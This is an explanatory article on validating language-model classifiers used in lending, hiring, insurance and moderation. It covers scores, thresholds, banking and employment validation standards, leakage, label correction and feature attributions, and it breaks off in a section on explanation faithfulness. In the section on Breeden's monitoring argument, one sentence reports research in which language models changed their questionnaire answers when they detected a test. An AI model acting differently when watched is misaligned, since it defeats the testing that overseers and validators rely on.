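# Validating language models used as classifiers in loan, hiring, insurance and content moderation decisions

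## What a language-model classifier is and what validation asks of it

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. Lenders have long used statistical classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't, and employers have used tests to sort job applicants. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also classify cases described in words. A language-model classifier is a language model that someone has prompted, or fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task), to give each case a score or a label such as approve, reject or refer.

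A lender can use a language model to sort loan applications, an employer to sort résumés, an insurer to look for fraudulent claims, and an online platform to decide which posts break its rules. It is hard to establish how many organisations already do this. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies screen résumés with off-the-shelf general-purpose models, but say that business secrecy makes reliable figures unavailable.

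Validation means finding out whether a classifier is good enough for the decision it is used for, and where it fails. Banks and employers had methods for this well before language models existed. Knowing what a language-model classifier produces helps show which of those methods still work.

### From generated text to a score

Older text classifiers such as BERT, a Google model from 2018, needed training on labelled examples for a fixed set of labels, as *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) recounts. A language model needs only a prompt containing the instructions, the criteria, the text of the case and the permitted answers. The model generates text, and ordinary software turns that text into a label. The software can search for an expected word, or the prompt can require a structured answer with one field for the label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes both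 methods and their shared drawback, that the label comes with no score. An insurer whose system flags too many claims therefore has no score threshold to raise, and though it can reword the prompt, that may not reduce the number of flags.

There are three common ways to get a score. One is to read the probability of the label itself. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. If the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", with logits a and b, the score ignores every other token and compares those two:

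score = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With logits of 3 and 1, the score for "yes" is 0.88. The method takes little computation. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical images, and each decision took 53 to 79 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

Reading a probability from the first answer token has problems, though. A model may favour one answer token whatever that token stands for. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the letters A and B as answers, and swapping their meanings changed the probability enough that every experiment there assigns the letters at random. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier findings that first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer a model goes on to write.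 If a model reasons in text before it answers, the first-token probability does not measure the probability of the final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) explains. Many suppliers also don't release token probabilities. They were unavailable for seven of the nine models tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026).

When token probabilities are unavailable, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 and nothing else. The number usually expresses confidence in the chosen answer, so the operator must convert it before using it to rank cases. For example, a model that answers "not fraud" with 95% confidence has put the probability of fraud at 5%. Sun and colleagues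 found that the converted numbers ranked cases surprisingly well on three question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

When asked how confident they are, language models produce few distinct values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B produced only eight distinct confidence values when labelling the sentiment of a whole dataset of film reviews, and that more than half of the reviews received exactly 95%. Sun and colleagues found a median of six usable thresholds in their experiments. An operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may therefore find no threshold that selects that share. Asking for more decimal places lowered ranking quality in all six model-and-dataset pairs tested.

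The remaining way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times, with its built-in randomness switched on, and count the answers. If seven out of ten are "fraud", the score is 0.7. This works with any supplier, but ten repeats allow only eleven possible scores and cost roughly ten times as much. Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest a hybrid for when token probabilities are available. The model outputs a number, and the software weights each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct scores from eight to 630. To reach 98% accuracy on the cases it kept, the system had to set aside 28.1% of all cases, down from 39.7%.

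The three kinds of score are not interchangeable. A validator comparing a stated number with a token probability has to check that both refer to the same answer to the same question, a rule set out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). A score of 0.8 also does not guarantee that eight in ten such cases turn out positive. That property is called calibration, and validators can establish it only from recorded outcomes.

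Some suppliers now sell systems that return the score directly. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which takes a case and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted within nine days of the release. They found clear gains in speed and cost, but no accuracy advantage from this form of output over label probabilities read from comparable ordinary models. TypeSafe says Jev is not a large language model but has not published its architecture or training data, so buyers can judge the probabilities only by testing them.

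### What a threshold does to the errors

To turn a score into a decision, someone picks a threshold. For example, an insurer might flag claims that score at or above the threshold and pay the rest. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, and a few standard measures quantify this tradeoff.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. At the chosen threshold, the system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and passes 95% of the honest ones.

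| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the system catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real positives, here only 180 of 670, or 27%. The other 490 flagged claims come from honest customers, who are so much more numerous that even a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones.

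Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The system classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the data. On a test set of half fraudulent and half honest claims, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of about 95%. A buyer who relied on that figure from a sales document would greatly overestimate the system's precision on real claims.

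Another measure, ranking ability, does not depend on a threshold. It is usually reported as AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A good AUC means that a useful threshold may exist, but it does not show whether the classifier uses one.

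A model can rank cases well and still classify them badly at its default threshold. Wienholt and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B, a model adapted for medicine, to identify the normal images in a set of chest X-rays. Its AUC was a strong 0.921. But a model that gives its more probable answer is implicitly using a threshold of 0.5, and at that threshold it called every X-ray abnormal, so its sensitivity for normal images was zero. The researchers then chose a threshold of 0.005 on separate validation images and changed nothing else. On the test images, sensitivity rose to 0.945, with specificity at 0.696. For another label, the presence of medical devices in the image, the best threshold was 0.899. Loan files are very different from X-rays, but any yes-or-no prompt has the same implicit threshold, and an organisation that never checks it accepts a trade-off between false positives and false negatives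 without having chosen it.

Thresholds also determine which cases a person sees. In the arrangement that Sun and colleagues study, the system approves or rejects a case on its own when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so nobody reviews a confident rejection. Other organisations describe their system as triage only, with people making every final decision, but people may never see the cases it doesn't flag. In the claims example, investigators see 670 claims, and the other 9,330, including 20 frauds, go through unread.

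If 1,000 people apply for a job and a recruiter has time to read only the 100 highest-scoring résumés, the ranking has in practice rejected the other 900 applicants, and the recruiter cannot correct scoring mistakes on résumés they never see. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) makes the same point that even when recruiters keep formal authority over hiring, the screening system can influence which applications get attention and how candidates are characterised before anyone reads their applications. Validation therefore has to cover the applications the system filtered out as well as those it passed on.

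### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to validate

The organisation writes the prompt, picks the form of the answer, chooses how to obtain a score and sets the threshold. The configured system consists of these choices, the model version and the model's settings, and the decisions depend on all of them.

Roy and colleagues measured how much one of these choices matters. They built 210 résumés for 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market. Each set started with a résumé that met all the required qualifications, and the variants removed up to three of those or added up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

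The form of the answer changed what the systems could detect. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé a mean score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the mean to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. When the same model had to answer shortlist or reject, it shortlisted every version every time. A validator who tested only the scores would have concluded that the model's output reflects missing qualifications, but an employer who then used the shortlist-or-reject version for this job would have shortlisted candidates who lacked them.

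Scores aren't comparable between models either. The score cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra's best cutoff matched its yes-or-no decisions almost perfectly, at 98.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the match rates for shortlisted and rejected résumés). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best cutoff reached only 78.4%, so no single cutoff would make its scores and decisions agree. An employer that switches models but keeps the old cutoff changes its hiring standard, probably without noticing.

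These résumés were synthetic, and agreement with a model's own verdicts does not measure who would do the job well. But the experiment shows that results for one configuration are weak evidence about another, even with the same model. A supplier's benchmark is therefore of limited use to a customer, because the supplier has not tested the customer's prompt, answer format or threshold.

### How banks validate models

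The fullest account of model validation comes from banking. Model risk management is a bank's set of practices for building, checking, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. From 2011, the standard American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with guidance of the same title, which keeps the main elements but excludes generative AI.

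The 2011 text divides validation into three core elements. One is conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Reviewers read the documentation, examine the evidence for the chosen method and variables, and check that the data used to develop the model represent the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount, since a large jump can mean the model is unstable.

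Outcome analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a past period that was not used to build the model and is long enough to match the forecast. If a model predicts default within two years, a fair back-test needs loans that are at least two years old. Because waiting for outcomes is slow, the guidance also recommends early-warning measures that begin soon after launch, but not as a substitute for back-testing.

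Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also study overrides, the cases in which a person reversed the model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that reliably improve the results, suggest that the model needs revision. The bank also benchmarks the model by running a rival model or process, often called a challenger, on the same cases. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the model wrong, because the challenger may be in error. The guidance also warns against reading too much into agreement.

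All of this applies to the whole chain of input, processing and reporting, and to purchased models as well as those built in-house. The banking approach to validation therefore covered something close to the configured system long before people began writing prompts for language models.

The techniques rest on a principle the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is that objective, informed reviewers must be able to find a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers need incentives that don't depend on the model's approval, the technical competence to criticise it, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their objections. The Federal Reserve and OCC treat independence as a means to effective challenge and would judge it by results, such as whether models have changed after a critical review.

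### How employers validate selection tests

Employment testing has its own vocabulary, which psychologists developed before American regulators adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Guidelines require an employer whose selection procedure produces adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, to carry out a formal study to show that the procedure relates to the job. The Guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt, though the concepts do not depend on the regulation. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed them from its hiring regulations.

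The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) recognises three kinds of study. A criterion-related study tests whether scores correlate with later job performance, for example whether applicants whom a screener rated highly became better employees. Of the three, it is the most similar to a bank's back-test, and it needs data that many employers lack. Under the Code's *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies*, employers should first determine whether such a study is technically feasible, which depends partly on having enough people to study.

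The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for content validity studies* accepts a selection procedure as content-valid insofar as what applicants must do is representative of the job. The classic example is a typing test for a typist. A résumé classifier fits this standard less well, because a résumé describes past work and is not a sample of the new job.

To establish construct validity, the employer has to show that the procedure measures an underlying trait, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness, and that the trait matters for the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for construct validity studies* calls this an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies.

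Researchers who test language models sometimes give "criterion validity" and "discriminant validity" different meanings. Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" for the share of résumé pairs in which a model picks the candidate with strictly more of the relevant qualifications. They use "discriminant validity" for how often the model declines to choose between two candidates who differ only in something irrelevant to the job, such as a name associated with a particular race. These measures are appealing largely because they don't require waiting years for performance data. But neither measures performance at work, so a model could get every pair right and still select poor employees if the job advertisement asked for the wrong qualifications.

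## Arguments over whether the logic of validation carries over

When a bank reviews a model's conceptual soundness, it examines the developer's reasons for choosing the variables, the formula and the data. An organisation that prompts a general-purpose language model made few of those choices, and the supplier that made them was not designing a tool for loans or résumés. Specialists disagree about how much this matters.

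### What reviewers asked of a credit scorecard

A traditional scorecard is a short table of points. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, describes the kind lenders use on application forms in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examination manual whose text dates from 2007. The developer assigns points to items such as income, length of employment, time at the current address and whether the applicant rents or owns, and the lender adds them up. The problems examiners know of include errors in the formula, a biased sample and unsuitable variables.

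The scorecard lists every variable it uses, so a reviewer can object to any of them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC also expected developers to identify and justify proxies, data that stand in for something the bank can't observe directly. A prompted model receives the whole text of the application. The prompt can list criteria, but nothing forces the model to use those and ignore the applicant's spelling or neighbourhood. A lender can limit what the model could use by deleting fields or passing on only selected facts, but it still won't know which of the remaining facts the model did use.

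Functional form is the shape of the formula that links the inputs to the score. In a points table, anyone can see whether an applicant would lose points for earning more. An open-weight language model is also fully specified mathematically, and anyone can download its billions of parameters, but a reviewer can't work out from them how an extra $10,000 of income affects the answer and has to test it on actual cases. The only formulas open to ordinary review are the ones the organisation adds itself, such as the threshold.

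It is even harder to find an equivalent of the development sample for a pretrained model. Scorecard developers use past borrowers whose repayment record they know. A pretrained model's training text may include a great deal about lending, but it isn't a sample of loans with known outcomes, and suppliers seldom disclose it. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a guide for examiners, mentions that a bank's policy may require developmental evidence from vendors, but the supplier of a general-purpose model has none about that bank's borrowers. If the bank has fine-tuned the model on its own loans, reviewers can examine that dataset in the usual way, but the model learned nearly everything else from data they can't see.

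A scorecard's developer can also write down its assumptions, such as the definition of default, the period covered, and the expectation that future borrowers will resemble past ones. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months. A language model asked for an applicant's "credit risk" returns a number without a definition or period. The prompt can supply both, but only testing will show whether the output changes sensibly when the prompt's period changes from 24 months to 12.

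The statement of purpose carries over easily, because any organisation can write down which decision the configured system supports and which cases it covers. A reviewer can get only partial information about variables and assumptions, and almost none about functional form or the development sample. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC allows other evidence where a review of theory is impractical, but the guidance excludes generative AI.

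### Validating the use and not the internals

One response is that these gaps don't matter much, because validation is about whether a system suits its use, and a bank can check that without knowing how it works internally. FICO scores are a precedent, since banks have relied on them for decades even though, as the FDIC notes, the details of the scoring are mostly confidential. Google, which has an interest in the answer because it sells language models to banks, argues that documentation should cover what a bank needs to use and validate a model but need not disclose code. In another policy paper, Google asks regulators to give weight to evaluations of outcomes as well as to explainability.

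People inside banks disagree about whether generative AI can be validated. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 opinion article from the trade publication Risk.net, quotes the AI head of a large global bank as saying of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that foundation models (the general-purpose models underneath such products) are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to classify each application built on one as a model and validate it before deployment. Sharma bases this position on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge the evidence.

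The AI head's objection is reasonable for Copilot, which has no single task, but much weaker for a classifier that reads insurance claims and returns one of two labels. In practice, most banks avoided the question by classing Copilot and similar products as productivity tools, a label that would be hard to justify for a system that turns down loan applicants. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) covers a Risk.net canvass of 13 banks, of which only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others decided whether to validate them according to the level of risk.

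The FICO precedent is also less helpful than it looks, because a FICO score has a known source of inputs, the credit report, and a fixed outcome to predict. More importantly, a reviewer can infer less from a language model's test accuracy than from a points table's. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan 2024, revised December 2025), a guide for economists, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides. The model predicted the next turn very accurately, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan. Another model predicted planetary orbits well without having learned the law of gravity, and its shortcuts failed on cases unlike its training data.

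Researchers built those models for the experiments, so they are indirect evidence about commercial products, though Ludwig and colleagues report similar failures in advanced reasoning models. A reviewer who can see that a scorecard adds points for income can work out how it will treat an income that nobody tested. But a language model's good results on salaried applicants are weak grounds for trusting it on the self-employed. Validation is still possible when a model's internals are unknown, but the tests must cover more kinds of case and the bank should approve a narrower use.

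### Breeden's case for monitoring

In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Joseph Breeden (2025) agrees that banks should test before launch but argues that such testing can't be the main safeguard. He is president of the Model Risk Managers' International Association and runs Deep Future Analytics, whose business includes AI monitoring.

A test before launch is informative if the model behaves the same way after launch. According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, another Risk.net article, validation assumes that defined inputs produce stable, repeatable outputs. Breeden thinks generative models break this assumption because they respond to unfamiliar inputs and changing contexts, produce text that nobody anticipated, and keep learning. A passed test may therefore mean little two months later, and back-tests lose much of their value. Breeden also cites research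 in which language models changed their answers to personality questionnaires when they detected a test. On this view, continuous monitoring must become the primary control.

Breeden doesn't expect people to do this unaided. Studies of airport screeners and nuclear weapons parts inspectors found that people are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. Reviewers also come to trust a system that is usually right. Breeden would have a second language model compare outputs with specific statements written by staff and send doubtful outputs to a person. He also wants firms to decide in advance when they would switch the system off, and to keep a challenger running on a small share of cases, because a firm with nothing to fall back on will be tempted to leave a faulty system in place.

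Much of this fits a customer-service chatbot better than a classifier. A deployed language model doesn't normally learn from the cases it processes, and its parameters stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it. But the supplier of a hosted model can do that without telling customers. Ludwig and colleagues cite a finding that identical prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o gave different results from month to month with no announced change. Breeden is therefore right to worry about stability, though partly for the wrong reason. An organisation can avoid unannounced replacement by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

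Novel text is also less of a problem, because a classifier returns approve, reject or refer. For approved loans, the lender eventually learns whether approval was right. A validator can give a model fewer clues that it is being tested by submitting old applications in exactly the same format as live ones.

Monitoring is also weaker in lending than in a call centre because errors take longer to detect. If a chatbot misstates an interest rate, a second model can immediately check the statement against the bank's product database. A lender can't look up whether a new borrower will repay over the next two years, and while it waits to find out, it turns away applicants whose repayment it will never observe. Monitoring can quickly detect a jump in approvals or a change in the applicants, but not whether the approvals are wrong. Informa's *Model risk management in the age of AI* quotes speakers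 who would put monitoring ahead of conceptual soundness for productivity tools and other uses that involve no forecast. That excludes loan screening, which forecasts repayment.

Breeden gives no figures comparing the faults firms catch before launch with those they catch afterwards. The argument is a persuasive reason to give every validation an expiry date, but it doesn't show that monitoring can replace tests on past outcomes as the main evidence when validating a classifier.

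### Treating the model as a measuring instrument

Ludwig and colleagues ask what has to be true for a language model's outputs to support a valid conclusion, and they ignore the model's internals. They treat the model roughly like a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy, which is still useful to someone who has checked it against a known weight.

Whether the logic of validation carries over depends on the task. In a prediction problem, the text helps forecast something outside it, such as whether a bill will pass or, in lending, whether a borrower will default. In an estimation problem, the model replaces a person who would read the text and record something about it, such as the bill's topic or whether a post contains a threat.

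For prediction problems they set one condition, "no training leakage". A test is misleading if the model saw the test cases during training and does better on them as a result. The risk depends on how far membership of the test set raises the chance that a text was in the training data:

overlap = P(in training data, given in test set) / P(in training data) − 1

If this is zero, the test result is fair. If it is positive and the model does better on familiar texts, the result overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

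Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always predicting failure would have done slightly better, since only 7.4% and 6.0% of the bills passed. When shown the first half of each description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, which is stronger evidence of leakage than its accuracy. Telling it to ignore everything after the bill's date only reduced that number to 330. For 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

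A bank that tests a model on its own unpublished loan files can be fairly confident that the model didn't see them in training, but a platform that tests on public posts can't. The safest choice is an open-weight model released before any of the test documents existed. Ludwig and colleagues also repeat a common warning against sending test data to closed models, because their suppliers may use it for further training.

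For estimation problems they recommend having people label a random sample and using it to correct the model's errors. Suppose a platform wants to know how many of 100,000 posts break its harassment rule. The model flags 12% of them. Moderators then label 1,000 posts chosen at random, with these results:

| | Moderators flag | Moderators pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 40 | 120 |
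| Model passes | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

In the sample the model flags 12% and the moderators flag 9%, so the model overstates the rate by three percentage points. The platform subtracts that error from the model's overall figure:

corrected rate = 12% − (12% − 9%) = 9%

Here the corrected rate is the same as the moderators' own rate, 12%, because the model flagged 9% of both the sample and the full set. If the model had flagged 13% of the sample, the corrected rate would be 12% − (13% − 9%) = 8%, since the sample would seem to contain more harassment than the full set. With the numbers in the table, this adjustment reduces the 95% margin of error from about 1.8 percentage points, using the moderators' labels alone, to about 1.4.

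The correction fixes the total but not the individual decisions. If the sample is typical, about 4,000 of the 12,000 flagged posts don't break the rule and about 1,000 of the 88,000 unflagged posts do, but the platform still doesn't know which ones. A corrected rate is good enough for a public report on harassment or for planning how many moderators to hire, but it doesn't help someone whose post the system wrongly removed.

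Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on bills that trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250. Estimates based on the model's labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

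A highly accurate model may still need correcting, because its errors can cluster. If most of them fall on posts in one dialect, a model that is right 95% of the time can badly misstate the difference between dialects, and nobody would notice without labelled data. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each. The choice of model and prompt changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of the estimated link between the labels and share returns.

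### Checking a label by regenerating the text

The correction treats careful human reading as the truth. Anne Lundgaard Hansen questions that assumption in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper. Annotators get tired and apply rules inconsistently, and Hansen cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. Hansen's alternative needs no human labels. It relies on the idea that if a label captures something important about a text, a model given the label should be able to write a similar text.

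One of Hansen's examples is a paragraph about market risk from JPMorgan Chase's annual report, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The test runs as follows:

1. The model labels the paragraph positive, neutral or negative. It chose negative.
2. A second prompt asks for 100 new passages with that label, and describes the subject, style and length in broad terms.
3. Another model converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then computes the cosine similarity between the original and each new passage, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.623.
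4. To see what average to expect from a correct label, the software puts a generated passage in the place of the original, since its label is correct by construction, and calculates the average again. Many repetitions (a bootstrap) give a range of normal values, and the cutoff is the value that only 5% of them fall below. It was 0.620, so the label passed narrowly.

The result counts only if two prerequisites hold. The first, annotation backtranslation, requires the model to give the passages it generated the same label it wrote them from at least 90% of the time, and here it did so every time. The second, separation, requires that passages written from different labels not be too similar.

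Simple sentiment labels passed the test on all five texts that Hansen tried. Labels on a five-point scale failed on two of the five, because the model gave the label "mostly negative" to only 7% and 5% of the passages it had written to fit that label. Labels for whether a text was clear or vague failed on three. The test also caught a real mistake, in which the model labelled the JPMorgan paragraph as discussing investments. On sentences from financial news, the test validated between 68% and 82% of the model's labels, depending on how much human annotators had agreed with each other. The model's labels matched the human ones for 65% to 92% of the sentences.

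The separation check seems to be a weak test of whether two labels are separate. As Hansen describes it, the cutoff comes from repeating the same comparison between the same two labels, so about 95% of results should pass no matter how similar the passages are. In the five-point experiment, the "mostly negative" passages were closer to the "negative" ones (0.639) than JPMorgan's own paragraph was (0.620), but the check still counted them as separate.

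Hansen acknowledges that the method can also miss errors that offset each other. Suppose a model labels positive texts negative and negative texts positive, and makes the same swap when it writes. It labels a positive text "negative" and then writes another positive text from that label, so the similarity is high. Both prerequisites hold as well. Hansen considers this very unlikely, and a complete swap probably is, but a milder version is easier to imagine. Hansen points out that a language model uses the same parameters to classify and to write, so if it uses odd criteria for what makes a résumé "professional", it may apply them consistently in both tasks and pass.

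The test also requires the model to write the text. A model may be able to detect hate speech but refuse to produce it, which rules out the test for one of the most obvious uses in content moderation.

A more basic problem for lending and hiring is that Hansen's test compares texts with texts, so at best it shows that a label describes a document well. A model may correctly label an applicant's letter as confident, and every regenerated letter may sound just as confident, even if confidence in a letter is unrelated to repayment. Human labels don't solve this, because an underwriter who reads the letter and expects default is making another forecast. Only repayment records can show a lender whether confident applicants repay.

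## Inspecting the model: stated reasons, feature attributions and internal states

Lenders usually have to tell applicants why they were refused. Validators also want to know why a model decides as it does, because it can do well on past cases for reasons that won't hold for future ones. In a points table, the points given for each factor explain the decision. With a language-model classifier, a validator can measure how the output responds to each input, read the reasons the model gives or, if the weights are public, examine the intermediate numbers it computes.

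### Dividing a score among its inputs

The usual tool for measuring how a model responds to its inputs is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It divides the score for one case among the case's features, meaning the separate facts in it, such as income or loan amount:

score = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M

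The baseline is the average score of some background applicants. To find the contributions, the software starts with a background applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the score. A swap's effect can depend on the swaps before it, so the software repeats the process in different orders and averages the results.

Suppose a model gives a background applicant an 80% chance of repaying. Swapping in only the real applicant's higher income raises this to 84%, swapping in only their larger debts lowers it to 70%, and swapping in both gives 78%.

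| Order of swaps | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +4 points | −6 points |
| Debts first | +8 points | −10 points |
| Average | +6 points | −8 points |

The two averages add up to −2 points, which is the difference between 80% and 78%.

Every swap needs a new score. That costs almost nothing with a points table, but with a language model it means another call. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, work out the cost for loans with 21 features, using four random orders and five background profiles:

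calls per case = orders × (features + 1) × background profiles = 4 × 22 × 5 = 440

Explaining 250 loans with SHAP took about 110,000 calls to the model, or about 440 per loan. An older version of SHAP would have needed about 2,205 per loan. Both figures are far too small to cover every order of the 21 features, of which there are about 51 quintillion, so the results are estimates.

SHAP also needs a score that can change by small amounts. The probabilities in a language model's written answers take only a few distinct values, so a feature with a small effect may appear to have none. A résumé also lacks the named fields of a loan form, so the validator has to decide whether to swap words, sentences or whole jobs, and the attributions will depend on that choice.

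### What attributions showed for loan applications

AlMarri and colleagues used public records from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender, on about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016. They trained LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest. They also gave three open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same 21 features for each test loan, with no examples, and asked for the probability of full repayment.

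| Model | AUC | Largest average attributions among ten reported features |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 | Sub-grade 0.062, annual income 0.026, loan term 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | Grade 0.079, sub-grade 0.046, credit utilisation 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | Grade 0.065, interest rate 0.048, sub-grade 0.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | Grade 0.025, annual income 0.014, debt-to-income ratio 0.006 |

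The language models ranked loans better than guessing but worse than LightGBM. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave a score of 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

Some of the differences in the last column are harmless. Sub-grades run from A1 to G5 and include the grade, so a model that relies on one gains little from the other. The difference in loan term is harder to dismiss. Loan term was LightGBM's third most important feature, but its attribution was 0.002 for Gemma and 0.000 for Qwen. A reviewer assessing conceptual soundness should ask why the language models hardly distinguish a five-year loan from a three-year one.

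As with any challenger, though, disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered that of all three language models. Most loan officers would agree with the language models, since lenders charge riskier borrowers higher rates. LightGBM's result may differ because the sub-grade already accounted for most of that risk.

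The researchers also asked each language model whether a given feature affects an application positively, negatively or not at all. They state in the abstract that these self-explanations often fail to match the attributions, but their detailed comparison covers only two features and shows one mismatch. For sub-grade, all three models' answers matched their attributions. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three answered "negative", and only Gemma's attributions contradicted this, turning positive at high ratios.

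*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, provides stronger evidence of a mismatch. They asked four open models the same question about every numerical feature in three tasks: predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the lapse of Hong Kong finance workers' licences. The models' answers matched the direction of their attributions for 25% to 50% of features on average, and for 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a short rationale. Guessing among three answers would give 33%.

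The researchers suspect that the models react to the names of features, treating anything called "profit" as good, and they suggest repeating the test with neutral labels. The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores. The researchers asked what impact a feature would have on "the classification task", and a model could take "positive" to mean useful for the task when they meant that the feature makes bankruptcy more likely. The models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and had to describe features in general rather than for a particular case. The result is a good reason not to ask a model how it uses its inputs in general, but it doesn't show whether the reasons a model gives for a particular decision are accurate.

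### Whether stated reasons predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested reasons for particular decisions with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their idea is that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. The observers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

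gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations eliminate, so raising accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Across seven datasets, including ones on income prediction and employee turnover, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

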